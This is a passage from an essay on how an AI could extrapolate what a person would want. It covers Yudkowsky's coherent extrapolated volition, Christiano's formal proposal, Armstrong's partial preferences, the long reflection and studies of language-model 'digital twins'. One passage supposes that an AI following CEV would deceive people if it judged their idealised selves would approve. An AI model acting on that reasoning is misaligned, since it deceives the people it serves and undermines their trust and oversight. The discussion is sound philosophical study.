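The extrapolation still limits what H can choose. Suppose H has the three versions of H+ that started with facts, principles and empathy. The three yes-or-no questions, about curing his daughter, enhancing his mind and giving most of his wealth to strangers, have eight possible sets of answers. The versions of H+ give only three of these sets, so H chooses among those and the other five are ruled out. All three include the cure, so his choice doesn't affect that. He also can't choose to enhance himself and keep most of his money, because no version of H+ wants both.

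But according to the paper, Greenie should follow the ideal self she would pick if she could see them all, not whichever one she actually picks. The paper admits that she can't see them all, so her choice is itself counterfactual, and someone has to extrapolate it. The paper also acknowledges that its solution works only if she would respond in a definite way, but her choice might depend on something as trivial as how she had slept.

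An AI could avoid this counterfactual by describing a few versions of H+ to H and asking him to choose. H's actual choice would be closer to a patient's consent. But the wording of the descriptions could influence him, as the wording of a disaster scenario influenced philosophers. H would also need to understand the versions. He could probably compare a biologist with an investor, but if one version were like galaxy Joe, he might understand little about it beyond a comparison with abstract jazz.

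## How does coherent extrapolated volition answer the question?

Under Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI would work out what people would want if they were different in certain ways, and act where they would agree. It would not describe several versions of H+ to H and let him choose. Yudkowsky guessed in 2004 that the AI would hurt people by arguing with them or even showing them its reasoning.

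In what he called poetic terms, he described an AI that looks for the wishes people would have if they "knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people they would like to be, and had spent longer growing up together. The AI acts only where those wishes converge and cohere, and it extrapolates and interprets them as people would want. CEV is about humanity as a whole, but most of its clauses describe changes to one person, so we can apply them to H.

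### What do the clauses mean?

The "knew more" clause applies to Fred and his two boxes. Yudkowsky also describes a stubborn Fred who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but who would be indignant to find box A empty. Correcting this Fred's belief doesn't give the AI a clear wish to follow.

In CEV, "thought faster" includes having more time to think, and Yudkowsky stretches it to include having more neurons. When a reader asked what the AI would be estimating, he described upgrading someone's mind with new knowledge, having them sit and think for a year, and seeing what their opinion was after fifty years of growing up. CEV combines more facts, more time and sometimes new faculties, so an objection to any one of these also applies to CEV.

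Yudkowsky explains "were more the people we wished we were" with an example in which Fred has decided to murder Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and someone has to stop him. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The AI predicts that Fred's wish to be free of hatred will grow stronger, even after he learns that celestial beings are a myth. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified that he had wanted to kill Steve. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition.

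The predicted horror can't establish this by itself. If the AI weakened Fred's conscience instead of his hatred, he might kill Steve and laugh at his old scruples. The difference is that Fred wants to lose his hatred but keep his conscience. So this clause helps most with people who have a view about which of their desires they would rather not have. The AI has much less evidence to use for a smoker who has never wondered whether he wants to want cigarettes. And if Fred admired ruthlessness, his extrapolated self would be more ruthless.

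A designer could try to prevent this by telling the AI to extrapolate only compassion. Yudkowsky replies that the designer's preference for compassion over hatred also came from a human mind, so the AI should extrapolate people's ability to make that judgement. He calls what we are "human" and what we wish we were "humane", and hopes CEV will find the second.

Yudkowsky includes "had grown up farther together" because an H+ who made all his decisions alone in a padded cell would be a poor guide to how H would actually develop. People change by talking to each other, and Yudkowsky hopes that some of these social forces make them nicer. This makes it hard to extrapolate only H, because his friends and his daughter have to be in the simulation, and the AI has to decide whether they become wiser too. That decision matters because H+ might want different things if he had outgrown everyone he loved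 than if they had grown as wise as he had.

The last two clauses are about the procedure itself. "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" refers to the AI's first check, where it works out which desires H wants it to count. "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" lets the AI rewrite or replace the procedure.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far an AI can trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. If H has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, his volition about bananas has some spread. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when H would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to H, but it also depends on how firm the steps of the extrapolation were. These two parts of distance can vary separately, since the AI might reach a conclusion by ten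 thousand secure steps that H could never follow, or make a shaky guess that he would understand at once.

When someone asks Fred the hunter-gatherer to specify an AI, his volition has both spread and distance. It has spread because his future selves would disagree with each other, and distance because he might not understand any of them. Wishing to be a better person can increase spread. If Fred hasn't decided what sort of person to become, that one uncertainty could affect hundreds of later choices. The wish can also reduce spread. Yudkowsky imagines someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City but who would predictably move to Australia if they were nicer.

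The three versions of H+ that began with facts, principles or empathy disagreed about whether to give most of H's wealth to strangers, which is also spread. Yudkowsky says the AI should leave such options open and wait for people to decide for themselves. So the AI would cure H's daughter, which all three versions want, and leave his money and his mind alone until he decides. This is sensible when waiting does little harm. But if the strangers will die this year without the money, waiting has the same effect on them as refusing.

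Spread also combines two kinds of uncertainty. Yudkowsky's sources of spread include quantum randomness, facts the AI doesn't know, and calculations it can't finish. In the last two cases, there may be a definite answer about what H would want that the AI can't find. An AI deciding whether to act can treat all three alike, but the difference matters when we ask whether an answer exists.

CEV doesn't require that H+ still be H. Instead, the AI relies largely on distance to judge when an extrapolation has gone too far from H to represent him. Distance comes in degrees, like Parfit's connectedness, but it depends on whether H could come to agree with H+ rather than on how much of H is left. An H+ who had lost all of H's memories would still be at a short distance if it only told him to drink more water, while one who had kept them all could be at a long distance if H couldn't understand what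 it wanted.

The idea of distance also works fairly well for the hundred small upgrades. Each version might find the next one easy to understand, but Yudkowsky says the AI must keep track of the distance as it increases. The hundredth version would then count as far from H even though no single step was large.

Coherent extrapolated volition does less well with Carlsmith's example of a novel that turns altruists into egoists. Egoism would seem obvious to the altruist once he had read the novel, so the egoist he would become is at no more than a medium distance from him. To exclude the novel, the AI needs the clause about extrapolating people as they wish to be extrapolated, and that clause works only if the altruist objects in advance to that kind of persuasion.

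The acceptable distance depends partly on who is extrapolating. Yudkowsky thinks a person helping a friend should go no further than the friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at predicting what their friends would want and too fond of running other people's lives for those people's own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should defer to him. An AI might predict Fred much better than a friend could, so Yudkowsky allows it to go further.

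### Why would a distant self get a veto?

Yudkowsky expects that an AI that extrapolated H far enough might produce a being too powerful and alien for H to understand. He wants the AI to take this being into account without obeying it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant selves would value cheesecake enormously, for no reason we can comprehend. He thinks this may not justify encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably justifies stopping them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

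The rule is that distance and spread should weaken "do this" much faster than they weaken "don't do that". This departs from maximising expected value, under which an 80% chance of something enormously valuable would normally justify a lot of cheesecake. It makes sense if one kind of mistake is easier to undo than the other. People who keep their cheesecakes can make more later, but they may not be able to recover something they have destroyed.

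Yudkowsky also says that steering people into a narrow slice of the possible futures should take more agreement than keeping them out of one. We can put numbers on the difference by counting bits. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely futures. Steering people into one particular future takes

log₂(1024) = 10 bits

of influence, while ruling out one of them takes

log₂(1024/1023) ≈ 0.0014 bits.

A veto is a small intervention as long as plenty of other options remain. Galaxy Joe told the human Joe that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. With only two worlds to choose from, vetoing the puppies also means telling him to create the mirrored machines, and either instruction takes a single bit. The rule protects H from an incomprehensible adviser only if the adviser can't veto nearly everything.

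Yudkowsky demoted these rules in the same essay, two days after writing them. He decided he had confused two purposes for CEV. It could be a place for people to live in, where the AI keeps acting on their extrapolated wishes, or only a starting procedure for finding out what people want instead. Rules that limit influence suit the first purpose. In a starting procedure, they could make it too hard to move on from whatever the programmers first wrote. For example, if people had to compromise on everything, they would also have to compromise on whether to drop that requirement.

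Yudkowsky had not given up the veto altogether. He still allowed that the rules might appear in the starting procedure if they didn't get in the way, and a later answer in the essay includes "long-distance vetoes" in a rule he says he would accept. But if the rule isn't fixed in advance, something else has to determine whether the AI follows the wishes of a self that H can't understand. Yudkowsky suggests leaving this to our medium-distance selves. He could imagine handing the world over to an incomprehensible volition, but he would want a comprehensible reason for doing so. H could eventually understand that reason, even if H never understood what the distant self wanted.

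### How can the procedure rewrite itself?

Once the AI has a rough version of people's volition, it can use that version to find out what procedure they would prefer. Yudkowsky's most general wording of the request is "Write a piece of code that humanity wants to run." That code might be a better way to extrapolate people, or it might have nothing to do with extrapolation.

The programmers then don't have to get everything right the first time, but they do need a starting procedure that is well defined and good enough to answer very hard questions. Yudkowsky gives the example of a made-up word, "flongy". We can't ask how you would define "flongy" if you were flongier, because nobody has said what it means. Similarly, we can't ask how you would define "wiser" if you were wiser without first saying what "wiser" means. The AI has to start from your current self. It can work out what you would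 mean by wisdom if you knew more and thought faster, then work out how that definition would change if you were wiser in that sense.

This partly answers the charge that letting H+ choose the procedure is circular. Each version chooses the procedure for the next one, and the first version comes from a definition that H+ had no part in. But the result may still depend on where the AI starts. A rule for finding square roots shows how. Take any number x and replace it with

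½(x + 9/x)

then repeat. Starting from 1, we get 5, then 3.4, then about 3.02, and the numbers settle on 3. Starting from −1, they settle on −3. Both results are stable, because applying the rule to 3 gives 3 and applying it to −3 gives −3. Starting from 0, we can't take even one step, because we can't divide by zero.

Two starting procedures might produce two versions of H+, each approving of its own procedure and rejecting the other. Yudkowsky accepts that this could happen. The AI could check whether one possible endpoint stood out as best. If several were each best by their own standards, he would be content as long as people ended up somewhere nice. He adds that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window could also change humanity's ultimate destiny.

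This attitude is reasonable for someone trying to avoid a disaster, but it gives up on a unique answer. It also relies on some idea of what counts as a nice place, and that idea doesn't come from any one of the endpoints.

The programmers could check the result before the AI acts on it. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But a good outcome might still shock the judge. He imagines showing America in 2000 to Americans from 1800. Some would be horrified that slavery was gone, and even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage. If H judged his own extrapolation and the result appalled him, the extrapolation might have gone wrong, or he might be recoiling from a good outcome as the Americans of 1800 would.

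A judge who could keep asking for new results would be choosing the outcome. Yudkowsky would allow the programmers about three tries, which gives them roughly 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future. Sixteen tries would give them 4 bits, and he thinks anyone who needs that many should rethink the whole strategy.

### What if people don't want anything coherent?

The calculation might show that humanity wants nothing in the required sense. Yudkowsky insists that the AI must not force an answer. When spread and muddle are too great, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down safely. He would let the AI vary how far it extrapolates and try the steps in a second order, but if neither helps, it should report failure.

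Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, is more confident that there will be an answer to find. It replaces the poetic clauses with three directions of extrapolation, taken to the limit: people would know everything the AI knew, consider every argument at the AI's speed, and know themselves perfectly, with more self-control or more power to change themselves.

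This version sets H+ at the level of the AI, whereas the 2004 text left the level open. The summary also omits the clause about growing up together and replaces the wish to be a better person with self-knowledge and self-control. The article acknowledges that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person ought to control the others. If Fred's hatred gained control of his mind, he could use his new powers to silence his conscience.

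According to Arbital, an AI should ignore matters on which people's extrapolated wishes don't cohere. If those wishes agree that people shouldn't be turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should protect people from becoming paperclips and do nothing about the toppings. If the AI finds no agreement even about the paperclips, the programmers have probably chosen a silly way to extrapolate people.

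The article makes a similar argument about one person with inconsistent wants. Suppose someone prefers onions to pineapple on their pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No ranking of the three toppings fits these choices, but a friend could still help. The friend could offer all three at once and see which one they pick, work out which they would enjoy most, or explain the inconsistency and see what they would ask for then. The friend could also let them choose and just make sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

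This shows that a person with inconsistent wants can still be helped, but not that there is one thing they would want, since the first three methods could lead to three different pizzas. The friend's choice of method hardly matters for pizza, but when an AI is deciding whether to enhance H's mind, the choice could matter more than anything else the AI does for him.

Calling a procedure silly because of its results also raises Enoch's complaint again. Someone who rejects every procedure that allows the paperclips already has a view about what the answer should be. Rejecting procedures on that basis is a sensible way to test a machine, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the machine's calculation defines what is right. The article also describes a practical danger. If a project needed a dozen attempts, the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose flaws went unnoticed.

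### Do new circumstances create new values?

*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an online essay by Alexander Kruel, questions whether there is a fixed person for the AI to extrapolate. Kruel compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether every cell in a certain kind of simulation will eventually die out. With a different education, the hunter-gatherer might have become the computer scientist. Kruel concludes that a person has no set of values they "really" want, because dramatic changes in circumstances alter what they value.

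Learning is one of these changes. Someone who already knows a film has less reason to watch it, and hunting matters less to someone who can buy meat at a supermarket. So an H+ who knew everything might have lost many of H's wants just by satisfying his curiosity.

One reader replied that the AI asks what H+ thinks H should want, not what H+ itself wants now, and people often recommend films that they have no desire to see again. This is the advice model. It resolves the film example but doesn't fully resolve the hunter example, because an H+ who had come to care only about mathematics might sincerely advise the hunter to give up hunting for study.

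Another reader argued that if H's wants depend on his circumstances, the AI should look for the general principles he would use to decide what to do in each situation. If his wants depend on many details, the question is harder to answer, but it may still have an answer. For instance, the hunter and the computer scientist might both want the respect of the people around them and differ only in how they could get it. But the hunter might simply love hunting, in which case no shared principle explains both lives.

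Arbital's article on extrapolated volition as a moral theory suggests a different response. Suppose H is offered a pill that would make him want to murder people. He shouldn't reason that the murders will be fine because he will approve of them by then. On this theory, what is right for H depends on the mind he has now, so the pill would change what he wants but not what is right. Similarly, if a university education would replace the hunter's values, it doesn't follow that an AI should serve the new ones.

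The AI then has to distinguish education that improves the hunter's judgement from education that works like the pill. The article relies on the conditions a person would endorse for telling a valid argument from one that merely changes their mind. Someone who has never heard of a university may have no such conditions for judging a university education.

Kruel also worries that the AI would spoil some of the things people value just by existing. Scientists might care less about making discoveries if they could ask a machine for the answers. Readers replied that an AI that understood this could refuse to answer. Kruel thought it would have to turn itself off, since any problem it left for people to solve would be artificial. Yudkowsky's text allows for this, because the AI should replace itself or shut down if people's extrapolated wishes were against having it. But even shutting down might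 not restore the scientists' motivation if people still knew they could rebuild the AI.

In the same discussion, someone suggested considering the CEV of a dog, which would probably involve being top dog and eating a lot of raw meat. Another reader replied that the question doesn't apply to dogs, because a dog has no wishes about how anyone should extrapolate it. This is a second reason to doubt that the Council in Conitzer's memoirs can find out what ants would want. The question applies better to H, who has some wishes of this kind, though they may be few and vague.

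### From one person to everyone

Yudkowsky considered building an AI that follows each person's volition separately, but rejected it as a starting point because people with separate procedures might have no way to redesign the whole arrangement, whereas people who began with a joint procedure could vote to switch to separate ones. He also worried that an AI extrapolating only the mind of a six-month-old baby might produce a very powerful infant, since that mind contains no plan to become an adult human. Extrapolating H has the same problem to some extent, because much of what he would naturally become depends on other people and isn't yet in his head.

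It may also be easier to predict a population than a person. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposal. If each person independently had an 80% chance of agreeing, a group of about 2,700 people would be enough for a prediction that precise. But the AI could still predict only that H would probably agree. So even if CEV worked well for humanity, the AI might not be able to predict what a particular person would want.

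Yudkowsky doesn't want to combine people's wishes by simple majority vote. He would let a strong, clear wish held by 10% of people counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Arbital suggests combining wishes through Bostrom's parliament, in which delegates bargain on people's behalf. In Bostrom's version, the delegates negotiate as if a lottery would decide each vote, so that even a small group has something to bargain with.

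Thomas Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) shows how this could go wrong. Suppose a few fanatics sincerely want the AI to torment everyone else. The other delegates must negotiate as if the fanatics might win the lottery, so they will accept a terrible bargain to avoid a worse outcome.

In a note added to Arbital's article in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed, and gave an example with numbers. Suppose that 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 to each of the others, the lottery is worth

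0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

to them. They would be slightly better off accepting a future worth nothing to them, so the fanatics could demand everything.

Cederborg proposes that the AI count a preference about a person only if it expresses concern for that person's well-being or the person would approve of counting it. A parliament of H's own possible selves could have the same problem if it used the lottery and one member despised what H is now. Cederborg's rule would help there only if the AI gave the actual H a say separate from the members'.

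### Why not build it first?

Arbital presents CEV as the ideal thing to do with a superintelligence, but only for builders who are extremely confident that they can give an AI a very complicated goal. It advises against CEV for a first attempt. The AI would have to act on its own with no fixed end to its task, which makes mistakes harder to contain. Its goal would refer to itself, and phrases like "know more" already involve judgements about value. The programmers might first have to teach an AI to understand what they mean in general, and then ask it to carry out CEV. If they have twenty years or less before such systems arrive, Arbital recommends that they aim for an AI that does one limited job. People could agree in advance to try CEV next.

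In his 2023 note, Yudkowsky went further, writing that humans of ordinary intelligence probably shouldn't try to implement CEV, even with a long time to think about it. If he is right, people would have to become more intelligent before they could safely write the procedure. They would then already be a short way towards H+, and whoever enhanced them would have to decide what to change without CEV to guide them.

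In the meantime, AI companies have had to give their systems values. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the character the company wants its AI model Claude to have. Carlsmith, who doubts that there is a neutral way to idealise a person, is one of its two lead authors. The constitution uses "good values" to mean genuine care and ethical motivation, combined with the practical wisdom to apply them, rather than a fixed set of "correct" values.

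*The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a passage in which Anthropic puts ethical practice ahead of ethical theory. Anthropic hopes Claude can be ethical, as a person can, without first resolving difficult philosophical questions. It wants people from many ethical traditions to find Claude's conduct sensible, open-minded and alert to cultural differences. This standard is based on what people would recognise as good conduct, and it doesn't require anyone to work out what they would want if they were superhuman.

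Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, even when Claude is confident in its own ethical reasoning, because imperfect training might have given Claude bad values without anyone noticing. Yudkowsky wanted people's distant selves to be able to stop an AI from doing something they would regret. Under the constitution, present-day people can stop it, although they know much less. Anthropic expects parts of the document to look misguided later, and intends to revise it as its understanding improves.

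## Can the question be answered without imagining a fully superhuman self?

If people of ordinary intelligence shouldn't try to write CEV, an AI might be able to rely on a less idealized version of H. It could consult H as he is now, giving him only time and good tools. It could correct only his smaller mistakes, or predict what he would say today. Or it could wait for him to make up his own mind, without imagining any other version of him.

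### An ordinary person with an unlimited computer

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to turn Bostrom's strategy into an exact definition. As far as he knew, it was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to something terrible if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he didn't think it was an adequate way to control one. In his summary, *formalizing value extrapolation* (2012), he says that people under threat of catastrophe should concentrate on surviving and leave as much philosophy as they can to "someone on a more relaxed schedule".

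That someone is a mathematical model of a real person, and the definition works roughly as follows.

1. Researchers record a person's brain or behaviour, and the model is the simplest one that fits the record.
2. The model has access to an idealised computer with unlimited memory and speed.
3. It can run any programs it likes, for as long as it likes.
4. When it has finished, it outputs a number.
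5. The AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible.

Telling an AI to raise the number can make sense, even though the number is as definite as a distant digit of pi. The person in the scenario can simulate worlds like Earth, with the AI in them, and output a high number if he likes what the AI did. Nobody could build the unlimited computer, so the AI can't run the scenario, but it can reason about how the scenario would turn out. We are fairly sure that the number would be low if the AI tortured people, and Christiano hopes that an AI as clever as we are could work this out too.

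One reader of the summary doubted this. If the brain recording in the definition were replaced with a scrambled code that only an unlimited computer could unscramble, the number would be the same. We would still expect torture to lower it, but an AI with only the definition couldn't know that. The original recording might be nearly as hard for the AI to interpret. This is less of a worry for an AI that has already learned a great deal about people from their writing.

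No designer has to decide how to make H superhuman, which is the proposal's main attraction for our purposes. H starts with the mind he has. If he wants new faculties, he can design them himself and ask a thousand copies of himself to check the design. In *What is paul-boxing?*, an online discussion of the proposal, Christiano calls this "explicit" extrapolation, because it is based on what a person would actually do in a favourable environment. He considers this extrapolation more important than the method of modelling the person, which he had mostly replaced by then.

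But someone still has to choose the environment. A reader of the summary imagined spending his life in a box, working on an obvious moral question such as whether to cure Brad of cancer, and said he might give the wrong answer out of spite after ten years. Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power would first make himself a very pleasant place to work, and probably create a community to work with. The reader then worried that these early choices could change everything that followed. H might start by creating an attractive companion and put off the question forever. His conclusions might also depend on whether he creates monks or city-dwellers for company.

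The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) makes a similar complaint about the model. Its author is less charitable and thinks less clearly when hungry, so perhaps a good model shouldn't get hungry. But being able to go hungry may be part of why people care about others who do. A designer could let the model feel hunger but not make decisions until it had eaten, but that would be another ethical decision presented as a technical detail. So would choosing how long to run the model, and people have much weaker intuitions about that than about right and wrong. The post acknowledges that the model's moral views might eventually settle, in which case the exact running time wouldn't matter.

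Christiano accepts that H's values might change during the process. He points out that anyone who found himself with an infinitely powerful computer would soon realise he was in a hypothetical situation, and might then think differently about how much people in hypothetical situations matter. Another reader warned that if H's values are partly selfish, the hypothetical H might tell the AI to serve him instead of the real H. Giving H more time doesn't remove this difference between what H+ wants for itself and what it wants for H.

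### When every step is approved

Christiano's later idea of small steps is less demanding than an unlimited computer. In the discussion of Carlsmith's essay, he said we don't want just any idealisation that approves of itself, but we can hope to avoid ending up with one by taking "little baby steps each of which ratifies the next". For example, H might trust himself more after a good night's sleep. The rested H might want a year free of money worries, and then to consult some experts. Each version of H judges only the next change, so nobody has to evaluate a galaxy-sized brain at the start.

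However, a person could reject the final version of himself even if each version approved of the next. Suppose H gives 60% of his concern to his family and would object to any adviser who gave them less than 40%. Each version of H will accept an upgrade that makes it wiser in other ways, as long as the family's share falls by no more than three percentage points. If seven upgrades each lower the share by three points, it ends at 39%, and the original H would reject the final version.

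The example assumes that all the changes go in the same direction. If each were equally likely to raise or lower the share, the typical drift would take about 44 steps to reach 20 points, which is still not many for a process that could go on for thousands of years. And the changes may well tend in one direction, for instance if the upgrades that make H better at reasoning also make him more impartial.

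The first H could keep a veto over every version. This would stop the drift, but it would also stop any improvement he couldn't understand, and he might veto a good outcome as the Americans of 1800 would have. He may be wrong to object to the seventh version, perhaps because he cares too little about strangers. But approval at each step was supposed to be the reason for trusting the result, and it doesn't prove that everything went right.

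### Staying close to home

Stuart Armstrong worries that idealising a person, as coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) does, can lead to bad end points that are hard to leave. A series of reasonable-looking steps could lead the person to values they would reject today. Armstrong has tried to avoid this by extrapolating the person's values instead of the person.

In a 2019 research agenda, Armstrong proposed that an AI start from "partial preferences", the limited comparisons people make when they imagine two situations that differ in some respect and feel that one is better. H might picture himself missing his daughter's birthday and wince, or picture a neighbour getting away with a lie and feel annoyed. The AI can also use brief hypothetical questions that H could answer without becoming a different person. It then weights these preferences and combines them into a single utility function.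 It adjusts the weights using H's preferences about his own preferences, such as a wish to be less envious.

It is harder to say how much to adjust the weights. Suppose H's caution has a weight of 3, his love of adventure has a weight of 2, and he wishes he were less cautious. His caution still outweighs his love of adventure if the wish reduces its weight by a quarter, to 2.25, but not if the wish reduces it by half, to 1.5. H has probably never considered which reduction he meant, so the designer has to choose a default.

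Armstrong aims for an adequate result and doesn't expect a uniquely correct one. He has described the task as constructing values that reasonably extend the ones people have. In exchange for giving up uniqueness, the AI never has to determine whether H+ is still H, or what a person with a brain the size of a galaxy would enjoy. The answers come from H at roughly his present level, so they have the faults of his present answers. The trolley studies found that the order of brief questions can shift people's verdicts, and Armstrong's method relies on many brief questions.

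H's existing preferences also have to cover situations he has never thought about. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) calls this the value generalization problem. It argues that human values have a rational structure in which some values generate others, so an AI can infer a person's unknown values from the known ones as well as from behaviour. If H values time with his daughter and she moves to Lisbon, the AI can infer that he will value flights to Lisbon. It is less clear how the AI could use this method to work out whether H should value a pleasure no human has ever had, because that value may not follow from anything he values now.

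A reader of Trott's *Alignment* defended a moderate version of CEV along similar lines. He guessed that extrapolation would point in a fairly consistent direction for someone twice as clever, with ten times as long to think and ten times as much information. With unlimited resources, it might not settle on a single answer. He compared this to a valley that looks smooth from a distance but has many separate hollows. On this view, CEV would indicate a direction, and an AI should follow it only as far as it gives sensible results.

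If he is right, an AI could do a lot of good before different ways of enhancing a person start to produce different wants. Another participant thought that people would love so many possible worlds, compared with the present one, that picking one of them at random would be a very good outcome. But it is only a guess that the early stages of enhancement would agree. One new fact was enough to lead the believer in ancestral ghosts in three different directions. And an H who is only twice as clever still won't understand everything a superintelligence proposes, so the AI will have to either leave those options alone or go beyond what that H can judge.

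### Predicting what H would have said

Under Trott's one-sentence instruction, the AI only has to predict what an ordinary person would have wanted. He suggested starting with a very good language model, a system that learns to predict text, and putting the instruction in its prompt.

A critic in the discussion of *Alignment* replied that such a model would produce whatever text was likely to follow that prompt on the internet. Given the heading "Notes From a Prompt Factory", it should continue with fiction, because no prompt factory exists and anyone who used that heading would be making it up. A better model would only be more certain that the text was fiction. The critic did not object to asking for a proof that there are infinitely many primes, since the internet is full of correct ones. But nobody yet knows how to build a working fusion power plant, so any blueprints online are wrong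 or invented, and a perfect predictor would reproduce the same kind of mistake.

What H would have wanted if he had understood a plan no human can understand is more like the blueprints than the primes. Trott answered that people are only clumps of molecules, yet we still find it useful to talk about their goals. The critic replied that a perfect simulation of a man's molecules would show him picking an apple, but perfectly predicting what people write about a power plant doesn't give anyone one.

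The objection is weaker against today's chatbots, because companies train them to do more than continue text, so they can try to answer the question about H. But this training also rewards some kinds of answer over others, so a chatbot's prediction may reflect what the training's designers consider a sensible wish.

In a late 2024 paper, Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested how well a language model could predict particular people's answers. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and had the model use each transcript to answer questions as that person. On the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about attitudes, the model gave the person's own answer about 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only about 81% of the time, so the model did about 85% as well as they did.

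A larger set of tests in 2025 was less encouraging. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of people from their answers to a long earlier questionnaire, then compared the twins with the people in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a twin's answers and its person's was about 0.2, so the twins accounted for only around 4% of the differences between people. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's. Giving the model detailed information about each person helped it capture differences between people but did little to improve its predictions of exact answers.

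These results are closer than they look, because a model can match many of a person's survey answers by giving the most common answer to each question, and doing so doesn't raise a correlation. Both tests used models that are now old, and newer ones may do better. In both tests, researchers could check the predictions against what people actually said, but they have no way to check a prediction of what H would want after a thousand years of thought. A model that predicts H's answers very well today could still be wrong about H+, and its success with the questionnaire might lead us to trust it too much.

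### Leaving H to change on his own

In his comment on paul-boxing, Christiano also mentions a simpler way to avoid defining H's values, which is to tell an AI to do whatever people want and let it reach conclusions like "when the time comes, ask people." The AI would then keep H safe, cure his daughter, answer his questions, and wait.

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have suggested something similar for humanity, which they call the long reflection. People would first make themselves safe from extinction and other permanent disasters, then spend a stable period, perhaps many centuries, working out what future they want before doing anything irreversible. Their descendants might become much wiser than we are, but they would be real people making their own decisions, so nobody would have to guess what they would decide.

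Real reflection removes the counterfactual, and H really does consent at each point. But it can only happen once. An AI that extrapolates H can simulate the facts-first, principles-first and empathy-first routes and notice that they lead to different conclusions about his money. If H takes one of these routes in real life, he will just end up with a firm opinion. Someone must also look after him while he reflects. If a company offers him the novel that turns altruists into egoists, the AI must either let him read it or keep it from him, and both choices affect who he becomes.

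In December 2024, Joel Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published a theory of appropriateness that doesn't aim at an end point. They suggest that people often decide what to do by asking, in effect, what a person like them does in a situation like this. The answer depends on the setting, so a joke that suits a comedy club may be wrong at a funeral. Communities maintain these conventions by approving of some behaviour and disapproving of the rest. An AI could learn them and follow the ones that fit its role, and people wouldn't have to agree on any deeper values.

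That could work well for most of what an AI does for H today. It would help less with enhancing his mind or using a galaxy, because no community has conventions for those. Conventions can also be terrible, and an AI that had learned to behave appropriately in a slave-owning town would have helped catch runaways.

In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) worry more about bad conventions than about disagreement. They point out that people say they want accurate and honest AI but tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. They also cite surveys on bribery. Fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said accepting a bribe is never justifiable, and 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. The European figure is weak evidence about values, because people who hate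 bribery can still believe that it works.

The proposed remedy is a fixed floor of four commitments: competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. The AI should solve the user's actual problem as competently as it can within the limits set by the other three, and refuse if it can't help within them. It can write a persuasive sales pitch but can't invent a customer's testimonial. The limits also apply to kind lies. Patients may be more likely to take a medicine if their doctor exaggerates how well it works, so an AI that cared only about results would learn to exaggerate. Under this proposal, the AI may choose its words and timing carefully, but it may not deceive the patient. Above the floor, it should adapt to people's different views on questions such as how to weigh growth against conservation.

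Kazeev and Phan describe CEV as "volitional all the way down", because its standard is always what people would want. An AI following CEV would deceive people if it concluded that their idealised selves would approve of some benevolent deception. Kazeev and Phan's floor rules out such deception whatever anyone would want. They also argue that accuracy and competence are already part of CEV, since nobody can extrapolate what people would want if they "knew more" without getting the facts right. They add that we can test an AI for both today.

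This gives H useful protection against a dishonest adviser, but it leaves most of his question open, because he wanted to know which goal to have. An honest, accurate, competent and lawful AI could help him join a monastery or move to a city. The paper measures competence against the user's own goal, and treats disputes over which goal to choose as legitimate disagreement.

The proposal also still relies on some extrapolation. The paper justifies the floor by what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want. It recommends research on systems that learn what people "would prefer given accurate information about consequences", which is close to Railton's question about Lonnie and the glass of milk.

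A defender of extrapolation can say that each alternative has to separate changes that improve H from changes that merely alter him. Christiano's proposal needs a favourable environment, Armstrong's needs weights, and whoever supervises a long reflection has to decide which influences to allow. Petersen (2020) describes a general form of the problem in *Machines learning values*. A learner seems to need a further background standard to judge one supposedly final value against another. The defender thinks the best candidate for this standard is what H would accept if he understood the matter better, which brings back at least a modest H+.

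Someone who prefers the alternatives can reply that the standard doesn't have to be complete. A court that doesn't know who committed a crime can still throw out a confession the police obtained by torture. Similarly, an AI could refuse to lie to H, drug him or show him hypnotic spirals without having a view about where his thinking should end up. This covers the flagrant cases but not Carlsmith's novel, which contains no lies and which H might freely choose to read.

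The defender has a similar difficulty. If judging between final values requires a further standard, H+ needs one too, and being superhuman doesn't supply it. H+ could predict exactly what the novel would do to H and still have to decide whether the change would be an improvement.
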